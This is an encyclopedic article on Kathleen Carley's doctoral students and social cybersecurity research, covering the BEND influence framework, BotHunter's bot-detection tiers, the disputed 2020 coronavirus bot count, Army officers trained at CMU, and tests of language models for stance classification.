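# Kathleen Carley's Doctoral Students and the Spread of Social Cybersecurity Research

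## Carley's research programme and the people she trained

Kathleen M. Carley is an American social scientist who has taught at Carnegie Mellon University since 1984. She helped found social cybersecurity, the study of how online manipulation changes beliefs, behaviour and communities, and how to detect and resist it. Researchers who worked under her have carried its methods into the US Army, universities and companies. They include David Beskow and Iain Cruickshank, both Army officers when they earned their doctorates, along with Joshua Uyheng, Thomas Magelinski, Lynnette Ng and Matthew Babcock.

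### What the field covers

*Social cybersecurity* (Carley, 2020) takes its definition of the field from the National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a report on research that could help intelligence analysts. Under this definition, researchers should describe, understand and forecast how online communication changes human behaviour and social, cultural and political outcomes, and build the means for a society to keep its essential character while others try to manipulate it online. Carley sat on the panel that produced the survey and had co-written a 2018 conference paper with nearly the same wording, so the official definition is largely her own.

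Ordinary cybersecurity protects machines and data from threats such as a thief stealing a password from a town hall's server. Social cybersecurity deals with people who use technology to "hack" other people, as Beskow and Carley (2019) put it in *Social Cybersecurity*, an article for the Army journal *Military Review*. For example, someone could use fifty fake accounts to persuade a town that its election has moved to Thursday, without breaking into any system or exploiting a technical flaw. Carley also distinguishes the field from cognitive security, which deals with how a message exploits the limits of an individual mind. She studies people as members of groups, where a manipulator can manipulate the group as well as the message.

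Carley counted 1,437 papers on social cybersecurity by the end of 2019, in journals from 43 disciplines, with disinformation the largest topic. She left out work on privacy, which she treated as a separate field. She also found that most of the researchers did not know of others in the field outside their own group, sometimes not even those at their own university.

### From organisations to online crowds

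Carley came to this work from the study of organisations. She took degrees in economics and political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then a doctorate in sociology at Harvard with a thesis titled *Consensus Construction*. Silmore, who profiled her for Carnegie Mellon's alumni magazine in 2011, names two people who mattered to her career: Harrison White, a pioneer of the mathematics of social networks, who taught her at Harvard, and Allen Newell, the computer scientist and cognitive psychologist she went to Pittsburgh to work with.

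Her books of the 1990s and early 2000s, among them *Computational Organization Theory* and *Designing Stress Resistant Organizations*, were about how organisations learn and perform. Much of the work relied on simulation, in which a researcher programs many simple actors, gives each some knowledge and contacts, and watches what happens to the whole as they interact over many rounds. In Construct, the group's long-running model of this kind, both the contacts and the beliefs change during the simulation. By 1991, Carley was giving talks with titles like "Coevolution of Structure and Culture". Her later account of online influence has the same two parts, who talks to whom and what they talk about.

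Carley has directed the Center for Computational Analysis of Social and Organizational Systems (CASOS) since September 1998. Security agencies took an interest in her work well before social media had much effect on politics. Her 2025 CV lists short courses in dynamic network analysis, the study of networks that change over time, for the Army's research laboratories in 2006 and the CIA in 2007. It also lists courses on bots and on hidden groups in Twitter in 2015 and 2016. Her second centre, the Center for Informed Democracy and Social Cybersecurity (IDeaS), dates from July 2019. The Knight Foundation, an American charity that supports journalism and civic life, paid $5 million to create it, according to *IDeaS in the News* by Carnegie Mellon University's IDeaS Center. Carley directs both centres, and some students, including Magelinski, belonged to both.

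### The shared toolkit

Nearly all the group's work starts with a network. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts when one follows, mentions, replies to or retweets the other. Hashtags and web addresses can be points too, which lets an analyst connect accounts that never interact but keep sharing the same page. An analyst can then easily use a computer to find the accounts with the most links, identify clusters of accounts that talk mostly among themselves, and compare one week with the next.

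ORA, the group's software for doing this, won the 2021 Richards Award, which the International Network for Social Network Analysis gives for network software. Its early reputation came from its use in war. Ian McCulloh, an Army officer who had been Carley's student, told Silmore that he ran a task force's data through ORA in Afghanistan and found insurgent targets in 15 minutes, a job that officers there thought would take a veteran analyst more than a week. This is McCulloh's own account, and much of the work behind it is classified.

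A bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or in part, and a bot score estimates the probability that an account is a bot. Beskow and Carley built BotHunter, a classifier that produces these scores. Carley warns that such tools produce results without explanations, and that their results often conflict because their makers trained them on different examples.

Stance classification uses a computer to decide whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a given target. Simple sentiment tools only mark the whole message as positive or negative. Carley gives the example of a post by someone who hates Russian interference and hates seeing the United States treated as evil. The wording is hostile, but the writer supports the United States. She says up to half of messages have this kind of mismatch, but does not describe the data behind the figure.

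### BEND

BEND is the group's framework for sorting what people do with these accounts and posts. It grew out of a list by Ben Nimmo, an analyst of Russian propaganda, who had described the propaganda's methods as dismiss, distort, dismay and distract. Carley thought the list too narrow because all four methods are negative and concern messages, while the campaigns her group had studied also used cheerful or helpful posts and changed who was in contact with whom. Beskow and Carley therefore published a list of sixteen manoeuvres, four for each letter of BEND.

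| Direction | Manoeuvres on the narrative | Manoeuvres on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Engage: bring up a related and relevant topic | Back: make an opinion leader more important, or create one |
| Positive | Explain: give details on the topic | Build: create a group, or the appearance of one |
| Positive | Excite: stir joy or excitement | Bridge: connect two or more groups |
| Positive | Enhance: encourage a group to carry on with the topic | Boost: make a group grow, or seem to |
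| Negative | Dismiss: argue that the topic does not matter | Neutralise: make an opinion leader less important |
| Negative | Distort: alter the main message | Nuke: break a group up, or seem to |
| Negative | Dismay: stir sadness, worry or anger | Narrow: cut a group off from other groups |
| Negative | Distract: switch to something irrelevant | Neglect: make a group shrink, or seem to |

"Positive" here has no moral meaning. A recruiter for a terrorist group who makes new members feel welcome is using positive manoeuvres.

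A hypothetical example shows how the sorting works. A town council wants to close the public swimming pool, and residents argue about it under a shared hashtag. One account posts, "They'll shut it in June and your kids will learn to swim in the river." Another posts, "Morning @Asha @Ben @Carla, look how many of us love this pool!" Asha, Ben and Carla have never talked to each other before, but by the next day each has replied to the other two.

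The post about the river is a narrative manoeuvre. An analyst would label it "dismay" because it makes parents afraid. The greeting is a network manoeuvre called "build". No two of Asha, Ben and Carla were linked before the greeting, and all three pairs are linked after it. ORA can measure this change without anyone reading the posts. The analyst would then check the bot scores of the two accounts that posted, classify the posts' stance towards the closure, and see whether the discussion under the hashtag shifted over the following days.

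None of this shows the analyst what the two accounts intended. A frightened parent could have written the first post and a friendly neighbour the second. Carley says only that the software finds messages "consistent with" a manoeuvre, and she lists identifying motives among the field's unsolved problems. The labels can also overlap, since the river post might count as explaining what closure would mean.

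Carley and her students most readily cite a case from Ukraine. Young men there who didn't know one another were posting provocative pictures of women on their own accounts. Bots began to mention several of them in the same tweet. The men noticed one another, started following one another and became a group, and the bots then added other material to the stream. Carley describes this material as information on where to get guns and how to join the fighting, while Beskow and Carley describe it as anti-Ukrainian and pro-Russian rhetoric. Neither article gives the number of men who acted on it. The case is good evidence that someone can use bots to assemble an audience, but much weaker evidence that the audience then did what that person wanted.

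Carley reports that her group has built measures for the BEND manoeuvres into ORA-PRO, a version of the software with social media tools, and has used them on NATO and naval exercises, elections and disasters. She does not report how often the measures label manoeuvres correctly. BEND's vocabulary has nevertheless spread. In March 2025 the group helped to run a two-week event in Florida where participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States practised spotting manoeuvres in synthetic social media data.

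BEND lists ways to influence people, so it can also help those who want to influence them, as the US Navy has openly acknowledged. Rear Admiral Charles Brown, then the Navy's chief of information, introduced a 2020 issue of its research magazine, Future Force, by commending BEND as a way to fight in what he called the social-cyber domain. He added that defence alone would not win. This is in some tension with the field's definition, which is about protecting a society's character, and the framework does not resolve that tension.

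### Sixty-one names

Carley's CV lists 61 people under doctoral theses she advised at Carnegie Mellon, some jointly with colleagues. The earliest thesis began in 1990. Fifty-two entries have an end date, seven (including Ng's) had none when she drew up the list, and she marked two "N/A" without explanation. The dates cover only the thesis stage, so they understate how long people spent in the group. For example, Beskow's entry starts in May 2019, but he had been working with her since August 2017.

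Thirty-seven of the 52 doctoral students finished before 2017, and most of them belong to the older programme. Zhiang Lin, the earliest, co-wrote the book on stress-resistant organisations with Carley. Marcelo Cataldo published with her on how programmers coordinate their work, Il-Chul Moon on simulating military command, and Jana Diesner on extracting names and categories from text. McCulloh, who finished in 2009, worked on networks.

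Matthew Benigni's thesis, *Detection and Analysis of Online Extremist Communities* (2017), shows the turn towards studying online manipulation. Benigni wanted to find Twitter users who supported the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS). He started with five known accounts and worked outwards in two steps to collect 119,156 accounts, which he then grouped by who mentioned whom. In two of the ten largest clusters, 41% and 21% of the accounts disappeared within a few months, during a Twitter crackdown on ISIS supporters. The figure did not pass 5% in any other cluster. Benigni used the vanished accounts in those two clusters to train a classifier to recognise other supporters. This was a clever way round the lack of labelled data, but the classifier partly learned whom Twitter chose to suspend. A later chapter covers bot networks in Ukraine, the Middle East and the United States.

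Twenty-two of the 61 students, including Benigni, finished in 2017 or later or were still at work. Many of their titles would have made little sense at CASOS in 1998. Sumeet Kumar wrote on detecting stance, and Aman Tyagi on climate change communication on social media. In *Finding and Characterizing Information Warfare Campaigns*, Beskow (2020) tried to identify whole campaigns quickly from their bots and memes. Uyheng finished *Narratives and Networks of Online Hate* in 2024. Students also continued to pursue the older interests. Jeremy Straughter, who finished in 2022, published with Carley on the burden of regulation, and Geoffrey Dobson published with her on simulated cyberattacks.

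Babcock was a postdoctoral researcher in Carley's group, not her doctoral student. Carnegie Mellon University's IDeaS Center lists him in *Our Faculty and Students* as a "Former Post-doctoral Associate" in the Institute for Software Research. He is not on the list of Carley's doctoral advisees or the separate list of students she supervised before the thesis stage.

### Who paid, and who sent students

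The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps, is the sponsor that appears most regularly in the acknowledgements. Benigni thanks it for three grants, one for tracking covert groups on Twitter. Beskow and Carley also name it, as does Charity Jacobs in the thesis proposal *Characterizing China's Information Campaigns* (2023), which the National Science Foundation also supported. Some of this money came through Minerva, a Defense Department programme for social science. In *About Our Research*, Carnegie Mellon University's IDeaS Center also lists the Air Force Research Laboratory and Accenture Labs, part of the consulting firm, as collaborators on particular projects.

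Lepird, one of the seven without an end date, says her research is for the Department of Defense and that a Knight fellowship funds her. Carley credits Minerva and the Knight Foundation with most of the growth in collaboration across the field in 2018 and 2019. Military sponsorship probably helps explain why so many of the group's early cases concern ISIS, Russia and NATO.

The Army's most visible contribution was its officers, who came to the programme on assignment, studied while still in uniform and owed the Army their next job. McCulloh was teaching at West Point, the Army's officer academy, when he applied to work with Carley full time, and he returned there with his doctorate. Beskow signed the *Military Review* article as both a lieutenant colonel and a doctoral candidate. In its list of *Awards*, Carnegie Mellon University's IDeaS Center gives Cruickshank's rank as captain at the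 time of his doctorate in 2020, and records that Jacobs and Janice Blane won Omar N. Bradley fellowships. These are $2,000 grants reserved for military officers, according to the United States Military Academy's *Omar N. Bradley Officer Research Fellowships in Mathematics*. By 2023 Benigni, one of the earlier officers, was at Army Futures Command and sat on the committee for Jacobs's thesis.

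## BotHunter and the problem of counting bots

Beskow, one of these officers, built BotHunter with Carley. Several of the group's later studies used it to estimate how many bots were taking part in a conversation. BotHunter is a family of classifiers, each for a different amount of data. Beskow calls these amounts "four different data granularities" in his thesis, and he and Carley call them tiers elsewhere.

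### Four tiers of data

The tiers exist because Twitter limited how quickly outsiders could download data. In *Its All in a Name*, Beskow and Carley (2018) describe them as follows.

| Tier | Data on each account | Items per account | Time to collect data on 250 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its name, or the text of one tweet | 1 | None, if the analyst already has the text |
| 1 | Its profile and one tweet | 2 | 1.9 seconds |
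| 2 | Its profile and tweet history | 200 or more | 3.7 minutes |
| 3 | All of this, plus the tweets of accounts connected to it | 50,000 or more | 20 hours |

At these speeds, a million accounts would take about two hours at Tier 1 and nine years at Tier 3. An analyst who wants to estimate the share of bots among all the accounts in an election debate has to use the lower tiers, and can save the higher ones for a few influential accounts.

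*You Are Known by Your Friends* (Beskow and Carley, 2020) describes what BotHunter measures. Tier 1 uses facts such as the account's age, number of followers, average number of tweets per day, and whether it still has the default picture. Tier 2 adds the account's last 200 tweets, which reveal its habits. For example, people stop tweeting when they sleep, while many bots tweet at all hours, so the program counts the tweets in each hour of the day and tests whether they are evenly spread.

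Tier 3 adds the network around the account. The program takes up to 250 followers, downloads the last 200 tweets of each, and links two accounts when one retweets, mentions or replies to the other. A person's followers often share friends and interests, so they form a dense network, while a bot's followers tend to form scattered, separate groups. Beskow and Carley expected this pattern to be hard to fake. A bot's owner can change its posting hours with a few lines of code, but can't easily arrange conversations among its followers.

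### Learning from random names

To train a classifier, researchers need accounts they already know are bots or humans. In 2018 some still relied on bots that a team at Texas A&M University had caught in 2011 with honey pots, accounts that post nonsense so that only bots will follow them. Beskow and Carley found a newer source while studying an attack in August 2017 on the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Many of the attacking accounts had names made of fifteen random letters and digits, like Wy3wU4HegLlvHgC. Few people would choose such a name, but random names are easy to generate for someone using a program to open thousands of accounts.

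They first trained a classifier to recognise the names, using 200,000 real names that they had checked were not random and 200,000 random ones that a computer had generated. Much of the evidence is in pairs of neighbouring characters. Pairs like "er" and "th" are common in names that people choose, while "y3" and "vh" are rare. The program gives a pair more weight if few other names contain it. It also counts capital and small letters, and computes the name's Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are:

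H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the name that character i makes up. In Wy3wU4HegLlvHgC, two characters appear twice and eleven appear once, for an entropy of about 3.6 bits. PittsburghMamma, a made-up human name of the same length, has 3.5 bits. The gap is small, and Beskow and Carley likewise found that entropy was useful only alongside the other evidence.

They combined the evidence with logistic regression, which weights each feature and converts the sum into a probability. It classified the names with 99.6% accuracy. They then required flagged names to have exactly 15 characters, with at least one capital letter, one lowercase letter and one digit. This rule misses some bots, since about 7% of random names contain no digit, but they preferred that to including humans.

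Beskow and Carley ran the classifier over 433 million tweets from December 2017 to June 2018 and got 1.7 million accounts to use as examples of bots. They read 1,000 of the names and found that about 1% contained real words or acronyms. They also looked up 100 of the accounts: Twitter had suspended five, eight had disappeared, and the other 87 all seemed automated. The 99.6% is therefore the classifier's accuracy at sorting names, and the evidence that the accounts are bots is the researchers' judgement of those 87.

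These bots were also unusual. They had a median of six followers and 54 tweets, compared with 277 and 8,216 for ordinary accounts. A classifier trained only on them will mostly recognise accounts that are new and have tweeted little. When Beskow and Carley trained a Tier 1 model on them alone and tested it on 337 bots of other kinds, it detected 59.

### What a score means

Beskow and Carley trained the main versions of BotHunter on a wider mix of accounts. Their examples of bots included the accounts with random names, accounts from the 2017 attack, accounts that Twitter had suspended, and accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Their examples of humans were an unchecked sample of 149,372 ordinary accounts. They accepted that some of these would be bots, since earlier research had estimated that bots made up 5% to 8% of Twitter accounts.

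Tiers 1 to 3 use a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is less than 100 days old, and ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". BotHunter's score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so a score of 0.7 means that 70% of them did. The share of accounts with that score that are actually bots can be different. Beskow and Carley trained the trees on equal numbers of bots and humans, and real conversations have a different mix.

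An analyst turns scores into labels by picking a threshold and counting every account above it as a bot. BotHunter's default is 0.5, but Beskow and Carley generally recommend a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. They also advise analysts to label 50 to 100 accounts by hand at each threshold they try on a new dataset.

When Beskow and Carley tested BotHunter on accounts from the same collections it was trained on, its accuracy was 80% at Tier 1, 83% at Tier 2 and 86% at Tier 3. It did worse on accounts from outside those collections. For this test they labelled 337 bots by hand, from the 2018 Swedish election, Russian propaganda and Middle Eastern conversations, and added an equal number of human accounts. The best version, a Tier 1 model trained on suspended accounts, classified 71% of the accounts correctly. It caught 184 of the bots and wrongly flagged 40 of the humans. The extra data at Tiers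 2 and 3 did not help here. Even 71% may overstate BotHunter's accuracy, because Beskow and Carley admit that their own rules of thumb for labelling may have resembled the model's.

### Why counts go wrong

A detector can be right about most accounts and still give a badly wrong count. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 accounts in a discussion are bots. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of humans will flag 90 of the bots and 90 of the 900 humans. Half of the flags are wrong, and bots appear to make up 18% of the accounts instead of 10%.

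In general, if p is the true share of bots, s the share of bots that the detector catches and f the share of humans that it wrongly flags, then:

apparent share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When bots are rare, most of the accounts flagged as bots are human. The best BotHunter model in the hand-labelled test caught 55% of bots and flagged 12% of humans. Among the 1,000 accounts, it would flag about 55 bots and 107 humans. If there were no bots, it would still flag about 12% of the accounts.

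An analyst who knows s and f can solve for p. But s and f both change from one conversation to the next, because they depend on which people and bots are taking part.

### The coronavirus figure

In the spring of 2020 the group's counts became international news. *If You're Talking About 'Coronavirus' on Twitter, You're Probably a Bot* (Owen, 2020), published in VICE on 23 April, reported that nearly half of those discussing the pandemic were bots, according to Carnegie Mellon research. The claim spread more widely after the researchers issued a statement on 20 May. Michigan Public (2020) put the figure at about 45% that day, based on more than 200 million tweets. Carley said that the activity looked like "a propaganda machine" and matched Russian and Chinese playbooks, but that proving this would take enormous resources. KQED (2020) noted that the study had not yet been published.

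News reports didn't make clear what the figure was a share of. Michigan Public's story first gives it as a share of accounts and then as a share of tweets. The two can be very different if bots tweet more than people. InsideHook described it as a share of the accounts discussing "reopening America", a much narrower group than everyone who mentioned the virus. *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020), a blog post that quotes the journalist Karen Hao, gives a range of 45% to 60%, compared with the 10% to 20% that Carley considered normal for elections and disasters. CBS News' *CMU Researchers* reports that 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters were bots. According to Forbes' *Bot Army Behind ‘Reopen America’ Push On Social Media, Study Finds* (2020), the study found that bots had largely driven the online push to end lockdowns. A count of bots can't establish that, since it doesn't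 measure whether anyone listened to them.

BotHunter probably produced the figure, though the evidence is circumstantial. InsideHook reports that the researchers used signals including followers, tweet frequency and account creation date, all of which BotHunter uses. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (Beskow and Carley, 2020), published in August, is the closest published match. It analysed 206 million coronavirus tweets from 15 March to 30 April, and BotHunter's Tier 1 model flagged 11.4 million of the 27.2 million accounts, or 42%.

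Beskow and Carley were more careful there than the headlines had been. They wrote that the "bots" would be better described as actors with bot-like characteristics, and that the share could be from about 25% to 48%, depending on the tool and the threshold. They used a threshold of 0.5, below the range they recommended elsewhere. At that level BotHunter flagged the accounts of Fox News, MSNBC and CBS News. It also flagged 1.5 million accounts less than three months old. Beskow and Carley took these mostly as a sign of bot armies, but allowed that some belonged to people stuck at home. BotHunter uses an account's age in its classification, so a wave of new human users would also have raised the count.

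They checked BotHunter against 200 hand-labelled accounts from the stream. The scores they report imply that about 168 of these were labelled as bots and 32 as humans, and that BotHunter wrongly flagged about eight of the humans. If it flagged a quarter of all humans in the stream, the true share of bots would be about 35%. But with only 32 humans in the sample, the real error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 43%, and at the top of that range human users alone could account for the whole 42%.

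BotHunter flagged about two thirds of the sample, compared with 42% of the whole stream. That gap is far too wide to be chance in a random sample of 200. Something about the sample or the labelling was different, so the sample can't show how accurate the headline was.

Twitter also objected to such counts. In *Bot or Not?*, a company blog post of 18 May 2020, Yoel Roth and Nick Pickles argued that outside tools often mistake people for bots because they use only public details, such as an account's name and how often it tweets. Beskow and Carley looked up a million accounts from their stream and found that Twitter had suspended just under 1%, far fewer than such tools count as bots. Suspensions don't measure the number of bots either, because Twitter suspended people for abuse and allowed many harmless bots.

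Academic critics made a similar case with data. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested Botometer, a detector from Indiana University, on accounts they already knew to be human or automated. Its scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and changed over time. For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, and found none that they would call a social bot. Neither study tested BotHunter, so they don't give its error rate. But BotHunter is also a random forest trained on labelled collections, and the 2020 count also relied on labels that nobody had checked one by one.

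### Ng's tests

Lynnette Ng, who defended her thesis in March 2026, has produced the fullest response from inside the group. She first tested whether BotHunter's label for an account stays the same as more of the account's tweets come in. *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026) describes how she followed 5,000 Twitter accounts for 150 days from September 2020 and counted how many changed from "human" to "bot" or back. At a threshold of 0.75, about 13% did, which she notes is in line with Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's findings.

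Most of the changes came early, so Ng recommends at least 10 days of tweets, or 20 tweets, for a stable label, and twice as much for a stable score. She also recommends a threshold of 0.7, because studies in the group had used thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, which made their bot shares hard to compare. These recommendations make counts more consistent, but a detector can still misclassify the same person every time.

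In her defence slides, also titled *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, Ng (2026) defines a cyborg, an account that a person and software run together, partly as one whose label changes three times. Some of these accounts may alternate between control by a person and by software, but others may belong to ordinary people whose scores lie near the threshold. The changes alone can't distinguish the two groups.

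A slide in the same set gives BotHunter's accuracy as 55% ± 28 points and the accuracy of Tiny-BotBuster, Ng's fastest detector, as 91% ± 8 points, but doesn't name the test data. The thesis gives several comparisons, none of which puts BotHunter at 55%.

| Ng's detector | Test accounts | Its accuracy | BotHunter's accuracy | Accounts BotHunter could process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | Public Twitter collections, plus her own from other platforms | 72.23% ± 18.33 | 63.61% ± 28.12, counting only accounts it could process | 55.04% |
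| BotBuster For Everyone | Seven public Twitter collections, plus Reddit and Instagram | 75.14% ± 18.78 | 34.62% ± 32.73 | 42.06% |
| Multilingual BotBuster | Three public Twitter collections, partly in translation | 82.79% ± 4.23 | 58.12% ± 18.83, in English only | Not given |

The 55 on the slide may be the share of accounts that BotHunter could process in the first comparison, and the 28 may be the spread of its accuracy there. If so, the slide's accuracy figure is about nine points too low. Either way, the spread matters more than the average, because BotHunter did very well on some collections and worse than a coin toss on others, and an analyst with a new dataset doesn't know which result to expect.

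The comparison's test data also favors Ng's detectors. Beskow and Carley designed BotHunter for Twitter, but some of the test accounts came from Reddit and Instagram. One of the Twitter collections, verified-2019, contains verified accounts, which BotBuster automatically treats as human. The thesis also gives inconsistent figures for BotBuster For Everyone, with 56.84% in the summary table and 75.14% in the text.

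Ng's detectors do have a practical advantage. BotBuster has separate models for an account's name, description, profile data and posts, and combines those it has data for. It can therefore score every account, including those that Twitter has since deleted. Tiny-BotBuster uses only data about the account and its posts, such as the number of retweets, and takes about 12 milliseconds per account, compared with 21 for BotHunter. *Tiny-BotBuster* describes the detector's use on Indonesia's 2024 elections.

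Analysts still can't use these detectors to determine which accounts are bots. When Ng checked BotBuster against human labels, 13.0% of the accounts were correctly flagged bots, 12.3% were missed bots and 13.3% were humans wrongly flagged as bots. Half of the flags were wrong, as in the swimming pool example. BotBuster's estimate of the share of bots was still almost right, at 26% compared with a true 25%, because the missed bots and wrongly flagged humans cancelled out. These errors won't cancel out in a conversation with fewer bots.

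### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Ng reports that bots consistently make up about 20% of accounts on X (formerly Twitter). This consistency is some evidence that the figure is accurate, but a detector that wrongly flags a fixed share of people would also give consistent results.

Checking has become harder since X ended free access to its data in 2023. Ng calls the old Twitter interface "now-deprecated", and one of her aims was to build detectors that work on stored data. The restrictions most affect BotHunter's Tiers 2 and 3, which need hundreds or tens of thousands of tweets per account. They also make it difficult to look up the flagged accounts and see whether people run them.

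Language models weaken the evidence that is easiest to collect. A bot's owner can now have a model write a plausible name, biography and posts for every account, which gives a Tier 0 classifier less to detect. Ng found that profile and activity data already identify bots better than text alone, and that bots and humans use similar amounts of moral and emotional language. She also found that simple rule-following bots persist alongside those that use generative AI, so older methods still detect some bots.

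Little is known about how well any of these detectors handles accounts whose posts are written by language models. The labelled collections that Ng names date from 2017 to 2019, apart from those she gathered herself in 2022, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector can identify newer bots. She also tried using language models as detectors, but she used GPT-2 and a small open model, both far weaker than the models of 2026.

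Bots may also learn to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) deals with bots that adapt through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats what works. Some researchers now compare an account's behaviour with its own past, and others look for groups of accounts that act together, whether or not software runs them. Tier 3 was Beskow and Carley's best hope for catching sophisticated bots, because a conversation among followers is hard to fake, but its data is also the hardest for researchers outside X to get.

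## Army officers who took the methods into service

In 2020, after finishing his doctorate, Beskow became chief data scientist at Army Cyber Command, the Army's headquarters for cyber operations. He had started in the infantry. His official West Point biography, *COL David Beskow*, lists tours in Afghanistan and in Iraq, where he commanded a company in eastern Baghdad in 2008. In 2015 he moved to the Army's Intelligence and Security Command and set up its first data science course for analysts who work with public sources. In 2017 he went to Carnegie Mellon.

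At Army Cyber Command he was also chief architect of the Information Advantage Platform, a data system for the command's work on information. He returned to West Point in 2022 and now directs its Operations Research Center, which works on problems for Army and Defense Department sponsors. On the Inside West Point podcast (*Bridging Human and Machine through Data Science with Colonel David Beskow*, 2024), he said the centre was processing about 400,000 news articles a day, in every language, and supplying them to Army Cyber Command as one of its biggest data feeds. Cadets were helping to build dashboards for the platform.

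Beskow clearly used his skills in the Army. There is less evidence that he used BotHunter there, because his work involved a feed of news articles, which has no accounts for BotHunter to score.

### The case he made to officers

While still a student, Beskow had written a 2019 article with Carley for *Military Review* explaining to fellow officers why they should care about social cybersecurity. They argue that a state can now weaken an opponent before any war starts by turning the opponent's people against one another and against their own institutions. Because so many people get their news on social media, a propagandist no longer has to be near the audience or get past an editor. Beskow and Carley think this makes open societies the most vulnerable. They contrast these with North Korea, where anyone who wants to influence the population still has to get physically close to it.

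Their main example is Russia, whose campaign they call an "information blitzkrieg". They write that if it is left unchecked, its strategic effects will match those of the German blitzkrieg at the start of the Second World War. They expect one of its aims to be to create distrust between the armed forces and the public, because a distrusted military gets less money and does its job worse.

They do not support the comparison with any measurement of how Russian messages affected people's beliefs. Later evidence on other countries' campaigns is a reason for caution. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, looks back at six networks of fake accounts that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections and that Twitter had traced to China and Iran. The networks posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes.

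Beskow and Carley end by asking the Army to educate its soldiers about online manipulation and to find its role alongside other government agencies. They also want clearer and more flexible rules on APIs, the interfaces that let a program read from a platform or post to it. Some military organisations faced severe restrictions on using APIs, and others had no clear rules. Beskow and Carley are wary of a popular remedy, a button for reporting false posts, because bots could use it to report accurate posts in bulk.

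### Cruickshank and multi-view clustering

Cruickshank finished his doctorate in the same year as Beskow. Small Wars Journal's biography *Iain Cruickshank* describes him as a major and a senior research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point. He earlier served with the 101st Airborne Division, the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. The biography is undated, so he may have left the institute since.

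Iain Cruickshank's thesis, titled *Multi-view Clustering of Social-based Data* in his publication list, is about grouping accounts or other items using several kinds of data, called "views", at once. One view of a set of accounts might be the hashtags they use, and another the accounts they retweet. A single view can mislead, because people on opposite sides of an argument often use the same hashtag.

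One way to combine views is to turn each into a network and look for the grouping that fits all the networks best. A common measure of fit is modularity, which compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would produce:

Q = Σ [ L_g / L − (d_g / 2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the network, L_g is the number inside group g, and d_g is the number of link ends that belong to the group's members.

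Suppose four accounts, Dee, Eli, Fay and Gus, are arguing about the swimming pool. All four use the same hashtag, so every pair is linked in the hashtag view. Dee and Eli share one web page, and Fay and Gus share another. In the retweet view, Dee is linked to Eli, Eli to Fay, and Fay to Gus.

| View | Links | Q for one group of four | Q for Dee and Eli, Fay and Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 6 | 0 | −0.17 |
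| Web pages | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Retweets | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.50 |

The four belong together if only hashtags are considered, but two pairs fit better when all three views are used. The example weights the views equally, and an analyst who trusted hashtags far more than the other views would get a different answer. The groups also need interpreting, since Dee and Eli could be working together or could both read the same local newspaper.

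Cruickshank has applied clustering to malware, terrorist organisations and hashtags about COVID-19. In a 2022 paper, he and his co-authors used modularity-based clustering to map state-sponsored information operations.

### Stance classification with language models

Analysts who have grouped accounts into clusters also want to know what those accounts are arguing for. Programs that classify stance used to need thousands of hand-labelled examples, and they often failed on new topics. In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification*, Cruickshank and Ng (2023) tested whether language models could classify stance with few or no labelled examples. They chose ten open models that an analyst could run on a high-end computer, with 2.7 billion to 40 billion parameters, and tried them on six collections of English tweets.

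They also compared seven ways of writing the prompt. The simplest asked only for the stance of a statement. Others added a definition of stance, the target, or a few worked examples. In one, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In the most elaborate, the model commented as a linguist, a subject expert and a heavy social media user, then argued both sides before deciding.

Cruickshank and Ng scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, with recall (R), the share of true cases that it finds:

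F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They averaged this over "agree", "disagree" and "neutral", so a model could not score well by always answering "neutral". The table compares the results with those of the older supervised models that came with each dataset. The last column shows the results for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, with worked examples in the prompt, which was one of the strongest combinations.

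| Dataset | Subject | Older model | Best language model result | Flan-UL2 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covid-lies | False beliefs about COVID-19 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| election2016 | US politicians | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| phemerumors | Rumours about disasters and unrest | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SemEval2016 | Abortion, climate change and other disputes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| srq | Replies about protests, a shooting and the Iran deal | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
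| wtwt | Company mergers | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The best language model result beat the older model on three datasets and tied on one, but it was picked from nearly 70 combinations after the answers were known. An analyst with new, unlabelled tweets has to choose a combination in advance. Flan-UL2 with examples beat the older model on only two datasets.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. On covid-lies, Flan-UL2 scored 0.13 with the simplest prompt and 0.50 once the prompt defined stance and named the target. This makes sense because stance depends on the target. The post about children learning to swim in the river is against closing the pool but may be for or against the council. Model size mattered less, and with worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon scored 0.35 on covid-lies while the 40-billion version scored 0.25.

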